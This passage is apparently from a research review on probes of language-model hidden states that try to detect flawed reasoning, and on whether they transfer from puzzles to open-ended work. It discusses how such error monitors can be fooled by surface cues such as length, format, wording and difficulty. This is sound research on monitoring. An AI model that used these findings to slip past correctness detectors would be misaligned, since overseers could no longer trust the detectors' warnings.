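| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on several datasets, excluding the test set |
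|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.660 | 0.905 |

The gains for the five newer models are too large for the simple account in the worked example. In that account, moving from one training domain to three can multiply d′ by at most √3, or about 1.7, but Qwen2-7B's improvement corresponds to a factor of about 3.2. SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER probably share something that TruthfulQA lacks, much like the directions of intermediate generality that Ying and colleagues describe. The joint probes may therefore have improved because their training data included a closely related dataset, rather than because the data was more varied. Training on each of the other datasets alone would help to distinguish these explanations,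 but all the single-dataset probes in this comparison were trained on TruthfulQA.

The averages also exclude HaluEval, the dataset where transfer was worst. The TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on it, while probes refitted on HaluEval reached about 0.99. Cho and colleagues conclude that HaluEval contains a signal of correctness, in a direction nearly perpendicular to the TruthfulQA one (absolute cosine 0.08). Perpendicular directions alone would produce scores near 0.5, so scores as low as 0.18 suggest that the TruthfulQA direction is partly reversed on HaluEval.

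Results from the original GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, also cast doubt on whether the refitted probes detect correctness. Probes on this model reached an in-domain AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, compared with 0.58 on SciQ. GPT-2 is unlikely to know the answers to HaluEval's questions so much better than the answers to SciQ's. The refitted probes may instead have relied on the difference in answer length that Zhang, Li and colleagues had to remove from HaluEval.

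Cho and colleagues also probed hidden states for answers supplied by the datasets. On CommonsenseQA with Qwen2-7B, their method scored 0.957 for supplied answers but 0.688 for answers the model had generated, which are the kind a detector would have to judge in use.

Training on smaller mixtures doesn't always help. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (Ha and Vo, 2025) tested probes on SWAG, a set of common-sense questions, using answers from Llama2-7B. The AUROC was 0.547 after training on general-knowledge questions, 0.534 after reading-comprehension questions and 0.548 after both. A probe trained on SWAG itself reached 0.776. With Mistral-7B, training on both gave 0.682, slightly better than either alone but well below the in-domain 0.835. In the worked example, the predicted gain from a second domain is also small, from 0.62 to 0.66. Ha and Vo used random forests,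 which combine many decision trees, so a linear probe might have done better.

The next table separates joint probes that had seen the test domain from those that hadn't.

| Study | Training data | Test domain included? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Truth types and both kinds of lying | Yes | About as good as the best single-domain probes |
| Azizian and colleagues | All seven tasks | Yes | Slightly worse than single-task probes |
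| Azizian and colleagues | Six other tasks | No | Much worse than single-task probes |
| Liu and colleagues | 41 datasets from other types of task | No | About 70% accuracy |
| Cho and colleagues | Three other question sets | No | AUROC of 0.73 to 0.91 for newer models |
| Ha and Vo | Two other tasks | No | AUROC of 0.55 and 0.68 on SWAG |

Probes trained jointly on several domains do well when those domains include the test domain. Examples are Yang and colleagues' probe for trivia and mathematics and Zhao and colleagues' combined circuit classifier. On unseen domains, results range from poor to good, and the best come from question sets that resemble one another.

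### Whether puzzles alone could reveal a general direction

Even if a general direction exists, a probe trained only on puzzles might not find it. Puzzles have a lot in common besides correctness, such as complete information and exact answers. Suppose that all puzzles therefore share a further direction *p*, at right angles to the others, which open-ended tasks lack:

puzzles: δ = g + 2p + 2s

open-ended tasks: δ = g + 2s

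Averaging over very many puzzle types removes the *s* parts but leaves g + 2p. The resulting probe has a d′ of 5/√5, or 2.24, and an AUROC of 0.94 on a new type of puzzle. On an open-ended task, its d′ is 1/√5 and its AUROC is 0.62. More puzzle generators wouldn't improve the open-ended score, and tests on unseen puzzles wouldn't reveal the poor transfer. In this example, *g* and *p* occur in the same proportion in every puzzle, so puzzle data can't separate them.

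If half of the training domains were varied tasks without *p*, the averaged probe would be *g* + *p*, and its AUROC on a new open-ended task would rise to 0.69. A probe using *g* alone would still do better, at 0.76.

Nobody has measured how large such a puzzle direction is, but existing results are compatible with a substantial one. Probes trained on logic worked fairly well on mathematics, while the trivia probe was close to chance on GSM8K, although the two studies read the hidden states at different times. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), classifiers that predict errors from individual neurons had a mean AUROC of 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, over five models. Classifiers trained on code, where programs can also check the answers, averaged 0.507 on other domains, and those trained on other domains averaged 0.515 on code.

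The remedy depends on why directions differ between datasets. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) suggests that the datasets may contain different kinds of error or may differ in their prompts, formats and labelling rules. If format is the main cause, researchers could vary the layout and wording of their puzzles until the probe no longer depends on either. If the kinds of error differ, researchers would need examples of errors from open-ended work, such as drawing a conclusion from too little evidence.

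Labelled examples from the target domain would help in either case. In the same study, adapting probes with 500 such examples brought the mean AUROC above 0.70 for Mistral-7B. Afrin and Shihab used only 16 labels to adjust scores, but adapting a probe takes far more because it has to learn a new ranking, not just a new threshold. A detector adapted with 500 judged traffic memos would no longer depend on puzzles alone.

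## Surface cues that look like signatures of reasoning

A probe can separate right answers from wrong ones without detecting anything about the reasoning. If the wrong answers in its training puzzles tend to be longer, use different words or come from harder questions, the probe can succeed by detecting length, wording or difficulty. Such a probe might transfer from one kind of puzzle to another, because long deductions are hard in most of them. On memos about traffic charges, it might flag difficult subjects instead of bad arguments. Researchers test for this by holding the suspected cue constant, or by giving the cue to an external baseline and checking whether the probe still does better.

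### Format

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues ran Qwen3-14B on 250 questions from each of three benchmarks. They labelled LogiQA 2.0 questions as deduction (applying rules), ARC-Challenge questions as induction (generalising from examples) and αNLI questions as abduction (choosing the best explanation for some observations). A linear probe on the last token of the question, at layer 32 of 40, predicted these labels with 100% accuracy.

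Each label belonged to a single benchmark, so the probe could have been identifying the benchmark instead. For example, LogiQA questions come with a passage to read, and αNLI questions have two options instead of four. To remove the effects of such differences, Sahoo and colleagues predicted each hidden state from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe was right about 33.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and they concluded that format explained the entire separation.

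The drop to chance accuracy doesn't show that the probe relied on surface cues, because each type of reasoning has its own benchmark. Suppose the average hidden state along some direction is 1 for deduction, 4 for induction and 7 for abduction. A regression that includes the benchmark predicts exactly these averages, and subtracting them leaves all three types with an average of 0. A linear probe then has nothing to separate, so its accuracy falls to chance whether the original differences came from page layout or from three distinct ways of reasoning.

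The experiment therefore shows that the perfect score was uninformative, not that Qwen3-14B has no signature for types of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed genuine signal, and suggest removing only the number of options and the response length. The original probe was still almost perfect on the two four-option benchmarks alone, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. But those two benchmarks also differ in subject and vocabulary, which the probe could have used to tell them apart.

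Correctness probes are less likely to rely on surface cues when their right and wrong answers come from the same benchmark, as in Zhang and colleagues' training sets. The problem returns when researchers pool benchmarks with different success rates. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B answered 94% of GSM8K questions and 60% of TriviaQA questions correctly. On an equal mixture of the two, a probe that detected only which benchmark a question came from would have an AUROC of 0.74. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring their joint probe on each benchmark separately.

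### Wording

Reasoning traces are full of characteristic phrases such as "wait", "therefore" and "let's break this down". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether supposed signatures of reasoning respond only to these phrases. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce a model's hidden state using only a few active units from a very large set. Researchers call these units features, as they do the transcoder units in Zhao and colleagues' graphs.

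Earlier studies looked for "reasoning features" by comparing how active each feature was on reasoning traces and on other text. Ma and colleagues did the same for 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and kept the 100 features with the largest difference in each. They then took the words that most activated each feature and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became significantly more active. This range includes small effects and uses each feature's strongest response to several ways of inserting the words. In the 14 combinations that Ma and colleagues describe most fully, 23% to 66% of the features showed large effects.

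Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, then searched for counterexamples to the features that had passed. In up to ten rounds per feature, it wrote text that contained no reasoning but was meant to activate the feature, and reworded passages of reasoning so that the feature would stay almost inactive. None of the 248 features tested counted as a genuine reasoning feature after this search. Some responded to phrases that introduce a plan, and others to formal phrases such as "We are given". The test is demanding, and a similar search might also find exceptions to features whose meaning nobody disputes. The result would be more informative if we also knew how often such features fail the test.

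Ma and colleagues suggest that sparsity itself favours cue words. In their simplified model, training minimises the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the total activation. When the features are at right angles, each activation *z* depends on the hidden state's value *h* along that feature's direction:

z = h − λ/2 if h is greater than λ/2, and 0 if h is between 0 and λ/2

Suppose a passage of reasoning adds 1 to the hidden state along a direction for the word "wait", and 0.1 along each of 100 other directions that reflect what the reasoning is about. The two parts have equal magnitude, since √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. With a sparsity penalty λ of 0.4, the autoencoder records 0.8 for the cue word and 0 for everything else. A linear probe could still add up the 100 small contributions, so the failure of single features is weak evidence against probes. Ma and colleagues say information about reasoning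 may be spread over many features.

Averaging a model's hidden states over longer stretches of text may help, because one "wait" makes little difference to the average, while a change of plan may affect many of the tokens. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) averaged hidden states over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and trained a sparse autoencoder to reproduce the averages. They looked for features that detect five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking (revising an earlier choice after meeting an obstacle). For each kind, they chose one feature and set a cutoff that the feature exceeded in at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents.

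A language model then rewrote 100 passages of each kind, keeping the reasoning but removing the words that usually signal it. For example, someone who finds a road blocked and tries another is backtracking, even if the passage never uses the word "wait". The word can also appear without backtracking, as in a request to wait by the entrance. The chunk-level feature detected 66% of the rewritten backtracking passages, while features from two autoencoders trained on single tokens detected fewer than 5%.

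The comparison is somewhat unfair to the token-level autoencoders, because the rewriting removed the words that had activated their features. The 66% result doesn't depend on the comparison, but backtracking was the most prominently reported case. Wang and colleagues also report an overall score, which averages how often a feature detects reasoning without the cue words and how often it stays inactive when the cue words appear without the reasoning. A feature that never became active would score 50%. Three versions of another chunk-level autoencoder scored between 59.2% and 64.0%, and the standard token-level one scored 46.6%. The model was also only reading passages that another model had written, so the feature marks backtracking described in a text, which may differ from the model's own backtracking as it solves a problem.

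*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied models' own traces on mathematics problems. Its probes distinguished eight kinds of step, such as recalling a formula, splitting up a problem and doing arithmetic. Because a single trace contains several kinds, a probe can't infer the label from the benchmark, which was possible in Sahoo and colleagues' study. For Qwen3-8B, the probe's mean AUROC was 0.937, compared with 0.849 for a classifier using only the words and 0.718 for one using only the step's position in the trace. On steps containing words typical of a different kind of step, the probe still scored 0.919. GPT-5 assigned the labels imperfectly, agreeing with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 sampled steps.

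*Structured but Silent* (2026) reports a similar result for probes that identify which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes got all three parts of the label right 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for classifiers that used only the text.

Hidden states can evidently contain more information about a step than its vocabulary does. But these labels identify the kind of step or request, not whether the model handled it correctly, and Jeong and colleagues built their main dataset only from correct solutions. When a research agent draws a conclusion from too little evidence, the step still looks like a deduction.

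### Difficulty

Models make more mistakes on hard questions, so a probe can predict mistakes by recognising hard questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving the same questions to Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and recording the hidden states at the end of each question, before any answer. They then trained probes to predict, for example, whether Qwen would answer correctly, using either Qwen's own hidden states or another model's. Llama's hidden states contain nothing about what happens inside Qwen, so if they predict Qwen's mistakes as well as Qwen's own do, both probes are probably relying on the question.

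On mathematics, probes on other models' states did at least as well as the probe on a model's own states. The own-state probe scored between 0.000 and 0.025 AUROC below the best alternative on both benchmarks, MATH and GSM1K (a newer set of school-level problems). On three sets of factual questions, only Gemma's own states had a clear advantage, of about 0.02.

This could still hide some private information, because the models succeeded or failed together on roughly three-quarters of the questions or more. Information in Llama's states about its own failure would then also predict Qwen's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes on a model's own states now scored higher in all nine comparisons, by 0.015 to 0.034. On mathematics, they scored between 0.060 lower and 0.012 higher,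 and adding the larger Qwen-3-32B did not change the overall pattern.

A plausible reason is that models differ in which facts they have memorised, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem itself. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, much of the predictive power remained for facts and for MATH, but not for GSM1K, where success depends on how the problem is put together. This account also fits Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' finding that a probe trained on trivia beat an external baseline on cities and birth years but not on GSM8K.

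Hidden states may add little to a baseline that already includes difficulty. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), they improved accuracy in predicting whether a model's answer would be correct by at most three percentage points over the best baseline, which is within the noise. They helped more in predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up, adding 7.4 points to a classifier based on the prompt's words.

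All of these predictions use only the question. Zhang and colleagues' probes instead read the hidden state after a finished attempt, when there is more to detect than the problem's difficulty. David's early-reasoning probe also kept some of its accuracy among problems of similar difficulty. A stricter test compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so that difficulty is identical.

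In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) ran this test on Ouro-RLTT, a small model that passes each token through its 48 layers four times. Each question gave a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, and Kirin left out any answer that stated a conclusion within those tokens. On 599 questions, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's own token probabilities.

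Most of that apparent lead came from a weak baseline. Question length and the number of deductions required scored 0.686 on their own. Kirin then generated 1,164 new questions, all at the two deepest levels, and fixed the analysis in advance. A baseline that combined token probabilities with six facts about the question scored 0.681, and the probe scored 0.683. Together they scored 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109.

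The probe scored the right answer above a wrong answer to the same question in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline, so it was detecting something besides the question's difficulty. But a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens did about as well, at 75%.

The cue may be how early the model states its conclusion. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier. The probe was right on 76% of those pairs and on 52% of the others. A model could also reach a conclusion too quickly in a policy memo, so this cue might transfer, but a detector wouldn't need hidden states to find it. Kirin also hasn't established the result elsewhere. The probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% of 102 pairs on a related version of the model, and guessing could explain both.

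### The visible answer

Probes that read an answer after the model has written it could also use the answer's text as a shortcut. In an earlier version of Kirin's test, the probe read everything up to the line that gives the final answer. A later check of 1,557 answers found that in 56% of them the correct conclusion already appeared before that line, so the probe could have been detecting a conclusion that was visible in the text.

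Simple features of the text can predict nearly as well as a probe of hidden states. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, compared a probe with a classifier that used eleven such features, including the frequency of sentences that check earlier work and the position of the final answer. On hard mathematics problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, and the text classifier's was 0.78 and 0.77, respectively. The probe's lead was below the 0.05 they had set in advance as the minimum for counting it as using information from the hidden states. Adding the probe's score to the text features still improved the predictions, which suggests that the score contained a little extra information.

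Subhnil and colleagues also looked for the step after which a solution could no longer be saved, using repeated continuations from different points in the trace to locate it. No single probe found this step more accurately than a rule that looked only at the length of the trace and predicted a late step. (A plain right-or-wrong label also hides such differences between types of failure.)

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that text features could do better than probes. They asked small models to write the conclusion of a logical argument and trained probes to predict whether it was correct. Their baseline used ten features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness. On the 4-billion-parameter model's answers, which two other language models judged, the baseline's AUROC was 0.947 under a strict standard of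 correctness and 0.970 under a lenient one, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the probes. These models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which is visible in the text itself.

The choice of labels also affected the result. When Villuri and colleagues used keyword matching to decide which answers were correct, the probes scored 0.856 and the text baseline 0.870. Keyword matching depends on the words in the answer, so any hidden state that reflects those words will partly predict the label. The resulting signal came from the labelling rule, but it still passed tests of transfer. A high score on a new task is therefore weak evidence for a signature of reasoning if the old and new labels share a fault.

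This matters for open-ended work, which is almost entirely writing. A probe that learned to recognise unfinished conclusions would look like an error detector on these puzzles, but it would not detect the flaw in a complete, fluent memo that ignores the main objection to the traffic charge.

### Checking conclusions instead of writing them

To remove the written answer as a cue, Villuri and colleagues gave the model a conclusion and asked whether it followed from the premises, allowing only YES or NO as an answer. They used 600 arguments, made by writing each of 30 logical structures on 20 topics. Each argument had a valid conclusion and a false one that differed by one change in meaning. For example, if the premises imply that the application builds and the module passes its tests, the false version might swap the application and the module.

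Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, answered YES all 1,200 times and so was right exactly half the time, but a linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from false conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 of the 30 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure, so the probe could not have memorised the structure it was tested on. Word overlap between the conclusion and the premises gave an AUROC of only 0.759.

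Most of this information was also present in the model's output. Before it writes a token, a language model gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit. The logit margin is the difference between two of them:

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

With only these two answers to choose from, the model picks YES whenever m is above 0. All 1,200 margins were above 0, but they tended to be larger for valid conclusions (AUROC 0.887). For example, if a valid conclusion has a margin of 4 and a false one has a margin of 2, the model accepts both, but a threshold of 3 would separate them. Villuri and colleagues fitted a threshold of 2.93, which raised accuracy on structures not used to fit it from 50% to 81%.

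| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy using the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's lead over the margin shrinks from about 0.08 in the smallest model to 0.01 in the larger two. (The largest model's written answers were less accurate mainly because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO.) A detector that asked the model a yes-or-no question about a memo and used the margin might therefore do nearly as well as a probe, at least for questions about whether a conclusion follows. It would not need hidden states, but the threshold fitted for one prompt wording only partly carried over to others.

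The false conclusions may also have sounded less plausible. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found that the directions for validity and plausibility are very similar in language models' hidden states, so a probe for validity could easily be detecting plausibility instead. Villuri and colleagues checked this by removing the premises, which leaves no way to judge whether the conclusion follows. The AUROC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, still far above chance, so much of the original score came from the conclusion alone. This was especially true when the false conclusion was a negation, where the AUROC without premises was 0.933.

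Making a conclusion false by swapping the roles of two things in it leaves fewer clues, because the sentence is still grammatical and uses the same words. On 46 such conclusions, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. This is good evidence that the hidden states reflect the relation between premises and conclusion, though the sample is small.

Villuri and colleagues ruled out plausibility as a cue with a task about an ant on a grid. The model reads a list of moves, such as three units left and two units up, followed by a claim about where the ant ends up. The false positions are the true endpoints of other paths, so the claim alone gives no clue to whether it is true, and a probe given only the claim scored exactly 0.500. On paths of two or three moves, the probe for Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.704 and the logit margin 0.587. On paths of four to six moves, which the model apparently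 couldn't follow without writing out its working, they scored only 0.581 and 0.538. A probe that relied on some leftover feature of the layout would have had no obvious reason to do worse on longer paths.

Some signals about logic pass strict controls, and the signal for valid conclusions also works on logical structures absent from its training data. But the new structures came with the same 20 topics, prompt and one-word answers as the training data. The maze probes likewise transferred only between paths of different lengths. All the material was synthetic, and Villuri and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for natural tasks with less certain labels.

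## Whether the signatures play a part in the reasoning

A probe can find information in a hidden state even if the model never uses that information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the hidden state and check whether the output changes as expected. This matters because a signal the model relies on may transfer to other tasks better than one that merely accompanies correct answers.

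Suppose a model solves a word problem exactly when it has represented the right quantity, because later layers calculate the answer from that representation. Half of the training problems are short, and the model solves 90% of the short ones and 10% of the long ones. A probe that detects only length then has an AUROC of 0.90 at predicting which answers are correct, but 0.50 on a new task where length makes no difference. A probe that detects the representation has an AUROC of 1 on the training problems, and also on the new task if the model solves it in the same way. The model may do so, since its weights are the same on every task, but it could also rely on different components.

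### Hidden states labelled by their effect

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas labelled each hidden state by its effect when copied into another run of the model, whereas most probes learn from labels that describe the text, such as whether a step is correct. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each question twice, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with an instruction to give only the answer. Using activation patching, they copied the states from the reasoning trace, one at a time, over the state at the last token of the answer-only prompt, and let the model answer. They called a state "recovering" if the answer was right and "failed" otherwise. Even a trace that ended in a wrong answer could contain recovering states.

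The 25 tasks were GSM8K, StrategyQA (a set of yes-or-no questions), and 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from logic and dates to sarcasm. On average, only 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's recovered the answer. Linear probes predicted the label on new questions from the same task with a mean AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

Early states recover the answer more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. To check this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among states at the same position in different traces. Probes trained on the shuffled labels scored only about 0.55 and 0.53, which rules out position as the main cue. A probe could still do well partly by recognising questions on which many states recover the answer, because each AUROC pools the states from all of a task's questions.

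These probes produced the transfer results described earlier, which were nearly always above chance but often not by much. For Qwen, the mean AUROC was 0.67 within a type of reasoning and 0.62 across types, slightly lower than for Llama. Llama's probes transferred especially badly from arithmetic to other types, with averages of only 0.55 to 0.60. That is discouraging for puzzle-trained detectors, since they are so often trained on arithmetic. Transfer between arithmetic tasks was better, but these are the only tasks with numerical answers, so the form of the answer may again be part of the reason. Labelling states by their causal effect doesn't ensure good transfer, because the probe can still learn anything that correlates with the label.

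### Directions that change the answer

Mehrafarin and Konstas also built a direction for each question from its own trace:

d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

Here c⁺ is the average of the question's recovering states and c⁻ is the average of its failed ones. The researchers rotated the direct prompt's last hidden state to point along *d*, without changing the state's length, and let the model write.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Qwen 2.5 7B accuracy |
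|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no change | 46% | 52% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| State rotated to the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| State rotated to the average failed state | 9% | 16% |
| State rotated to a direction averaged over the task | 46% | 50% |

When each question had its own direction, answering took 19 generated tokens on average, about a tenth as many as step-by-step reasoning. In one GSM8K problem, Ali has $21 and receives half of Leila's $100. Llama's direct answer was 121, but after the rotation it wrote that $21 + $50 = $71.

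The 85% doesn't measure how well Llama could do on new questions, because each direction was made using the correct answer to the question it is tested on. Mehrafarin and Konstas tried about 185 states per question for Llama and used the answer key to separate those that led to the correct answer from those that didn't. On a multiple-choice question, the successful states may have little in common except that they lead to "B", and averaging them would build that answer into the direction. This is less likely to explain the results on GSM8K, where a guess almost never succeeds and accuracy still rose from 9% to 86%. But a state from late in a trace may already contain the calculated result. When Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a model to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, accuracy stayed at the level of direct answering.

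Averaging the directions over a task removed the benefit, even on the questions the directions came from. The clear exceptions were GSM8K and Multistep Arithmetic, where the average may have just prompted the model to write out some steps. For Qwen, applying one task's average to another task lowered accuracy in 465 of 600 pairings. The states that work therefore have enough in common for a probe to detect them on other tasks, at least weakly, but the part that changes the answer seems mostly specific to the question. However, the averaged direction isn't the probe's direction, so these results don't directly test whether the model uses what the probe detects.

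### Signals that detect errors without repairing them

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly. They trained linear probes on 100 MATH problems to predict whether a finished trace had reached a wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC on 200 new problems was 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the model averaged 4.55 on wrong traces and 4.87 on right ones. Probe AUROCs were lower for the four other models they tested on new problems, between 0.72 and 0.85.

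They then tried to improve the model's answers in four ways:

- steering, which here means subtracting the probe's error direction from the hidden states as the model writes;
- generating 12 traces and keeping the one the probe rated least likely to be wrong;
- asking the model to review and correct its solution;
- patching in hidden states from a correct trace for the same problem.

| Attempt | Qwen2.5-3B, before and after | Qwen2.5-7B, before and after |
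|---|---|---|
| Steering, best setting | 53%, 56% | 60%, 64% |
| Choosing among 12 traces | 60%, 62% | 70%, 70% |
| Revising every answer | 60%, 57% | 70%, 67% |
| Patching, equal blend of both states | 65%, 0% | 33%, 7% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal. Only steering and patching provide evidence about whether the model uses the signal. Choosing among 12 traces tests only detection, and the probe failed that test. A perfect choice would have given 88% accuracy for the smaller model and 91% for the larger, while taking the most common answer gave 75% for both.

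The probe seems much worse at comparing attempts at one problem than at comparing different problems. On problems that Qwen2.5-3B sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, the average scores for right and wrong traces differed by 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normal, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. Much of the 0.95 therefore probably comes from recognising hard problems.

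The failed revisions are also weak evidence about the signal. Even when Yuan and colleagues asked for revisions only where the answer was wrong, accuracy rose by just one percentage point, so the limit was the model's ability to correct itself. Patching may have failed because states from one trace don't fit the text of another. Mehrafarin and Konstas also saw accuracy fall to 6% when they rotated the state at every generated token instead of once. In the patching experiment, subtracting the error direction did raise the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, but the reported percentages fit a test of only 15 problems, in which case the gain was two correct answers.

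A larger search for a useful direction also failed. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model from scratch on a game in which it combines six numbers to reach a target, backtracking when it hits a dead end. By the end of a trace, linear probes predicted with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the final answer would be right. They then steered the model with the probes' directions, with differences between average states, and with vectors optimised to make correct answers more likely. When they steered attention heads, no setting they show corrected more than 5 of 256 test problems, and the settings that corrected 5 also made 3 or 4 right answers wrong.

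Nwadike and colleagues also labelled each intermediate position by whether the target was still within reach. (Their example of a dead end is in fact solvable. It has the numbers 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 and a target of 425, and 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) = 425. The labels for final answers don't depend on this.)

These tests cover far more problems than Zhao and colleagues' repair of a single calculation, so they are better evidence about correctness signals in general. But they show only that simple changes along one direction don't help, and a model could still use the information in a more complicated way.

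Signatures of a settled answer have done better in causal tests. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used linear probes to predict the final answer before the model began reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. Steering along the probe's direction flipped answers much more often than steering along directions at right angles to it. So the model seems to use something close to what the probe detects, though a settled answer need not be correct.

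### Used features on altered inputs

The best evidence that used information transfers better comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They predicted whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would be right on five tasks:

- judging whether a price lies in a given range;
- finding the name that appears only once in a sentence;
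- naming the country a city is in;
- answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions;
- obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books.

They trained each method on ordinary inputs and tested it on ten kinds of altered input, two for each task. The changes included spelling mistakes, new wording and a different language.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, starts by locating the part of the hidden state that carries a key variable, such as a city's country. The researchers search for directions where swapping the values between runs changes the answer as expected. Suppose the model says that a new city is in France. The researchers copy the country part of the hidden state from that run into runs about other cities, which the model has already answered correctly. If those runs now also give "France", the model probably reached its answer about the new city in its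 usual way, and the method predicts that this answer is right. The method needs no examples of wrong answers.

The table shows AUROCs for six of the ten changes. The column for output probabilities gives the best of several versions.

| Task and change | Output probabilities | Probe on the prompt's last token | Probe on the used variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
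| Names, Chinese instead of American | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.997 |
| Cities, prompt in another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Cities, unusual examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, new wording | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. Some of that improvement may come from running the model many times. Comparing the two probes isolates the effect of using causal features, since they differ only in which part of the hidden state they read. On MMLU and Harry Potter, the two probes score almost the same because the key variable is at the last token. Over all six changes to the other three tasks, the probe on the used variable averaged 0.81 and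 the one on the last token 0.70. On ordinary inputs, the gap was only 0.03. This supports the idea that information the model uses is more robust, but when the researchers reworded the names task, a probe on the parts of the hidden state that don't carry the key variable scored 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the probe on the variable itself.

These changes are also much smaller than a move from puzzles to memos, because Huang and colleagues deliberately kept the way to solve each task the same. Like Kniazev and Fijalkow's Sudoku probes, the method depends on knowing which variables the model should compute, and nobody knows that for a policy memo. For MMLU, which covers many subjects, Huang and colleagues knew only how models select a lettered option. On ordinary MMLU inputs, output probabilities predicted correctness slightly better than counterfactual simulation did.

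### Whether a detector needs more than a correlation

A detector only has to flag bad work, so the failed repairs don't matter for this purpose. An error can leave a mark in the hidden states that no later layer uses, and that mark is still a useful warning if it also appears on new tasks. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) uses a probe this way on medical questions. The probe's confidence had no correlation with the effect of steering (r = −0.002), but its signal was still useful for deciding when the model should decline to answer.

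Huang and colleagues argue for a stricter standard, under which only features that the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. An unused feature predicts errors only while something else, such as the question's difficulty, links the two, and a new task may break that link. Yuan and colleagues' probes transferred poorly, which fits this argument. For the larger Qwen model, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.55 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, compared with 0.69 for a probe trained on ARC-Challenge itself. This result only weakly supports the argument, because the failed repairs did not show that the MATH signal was unused.

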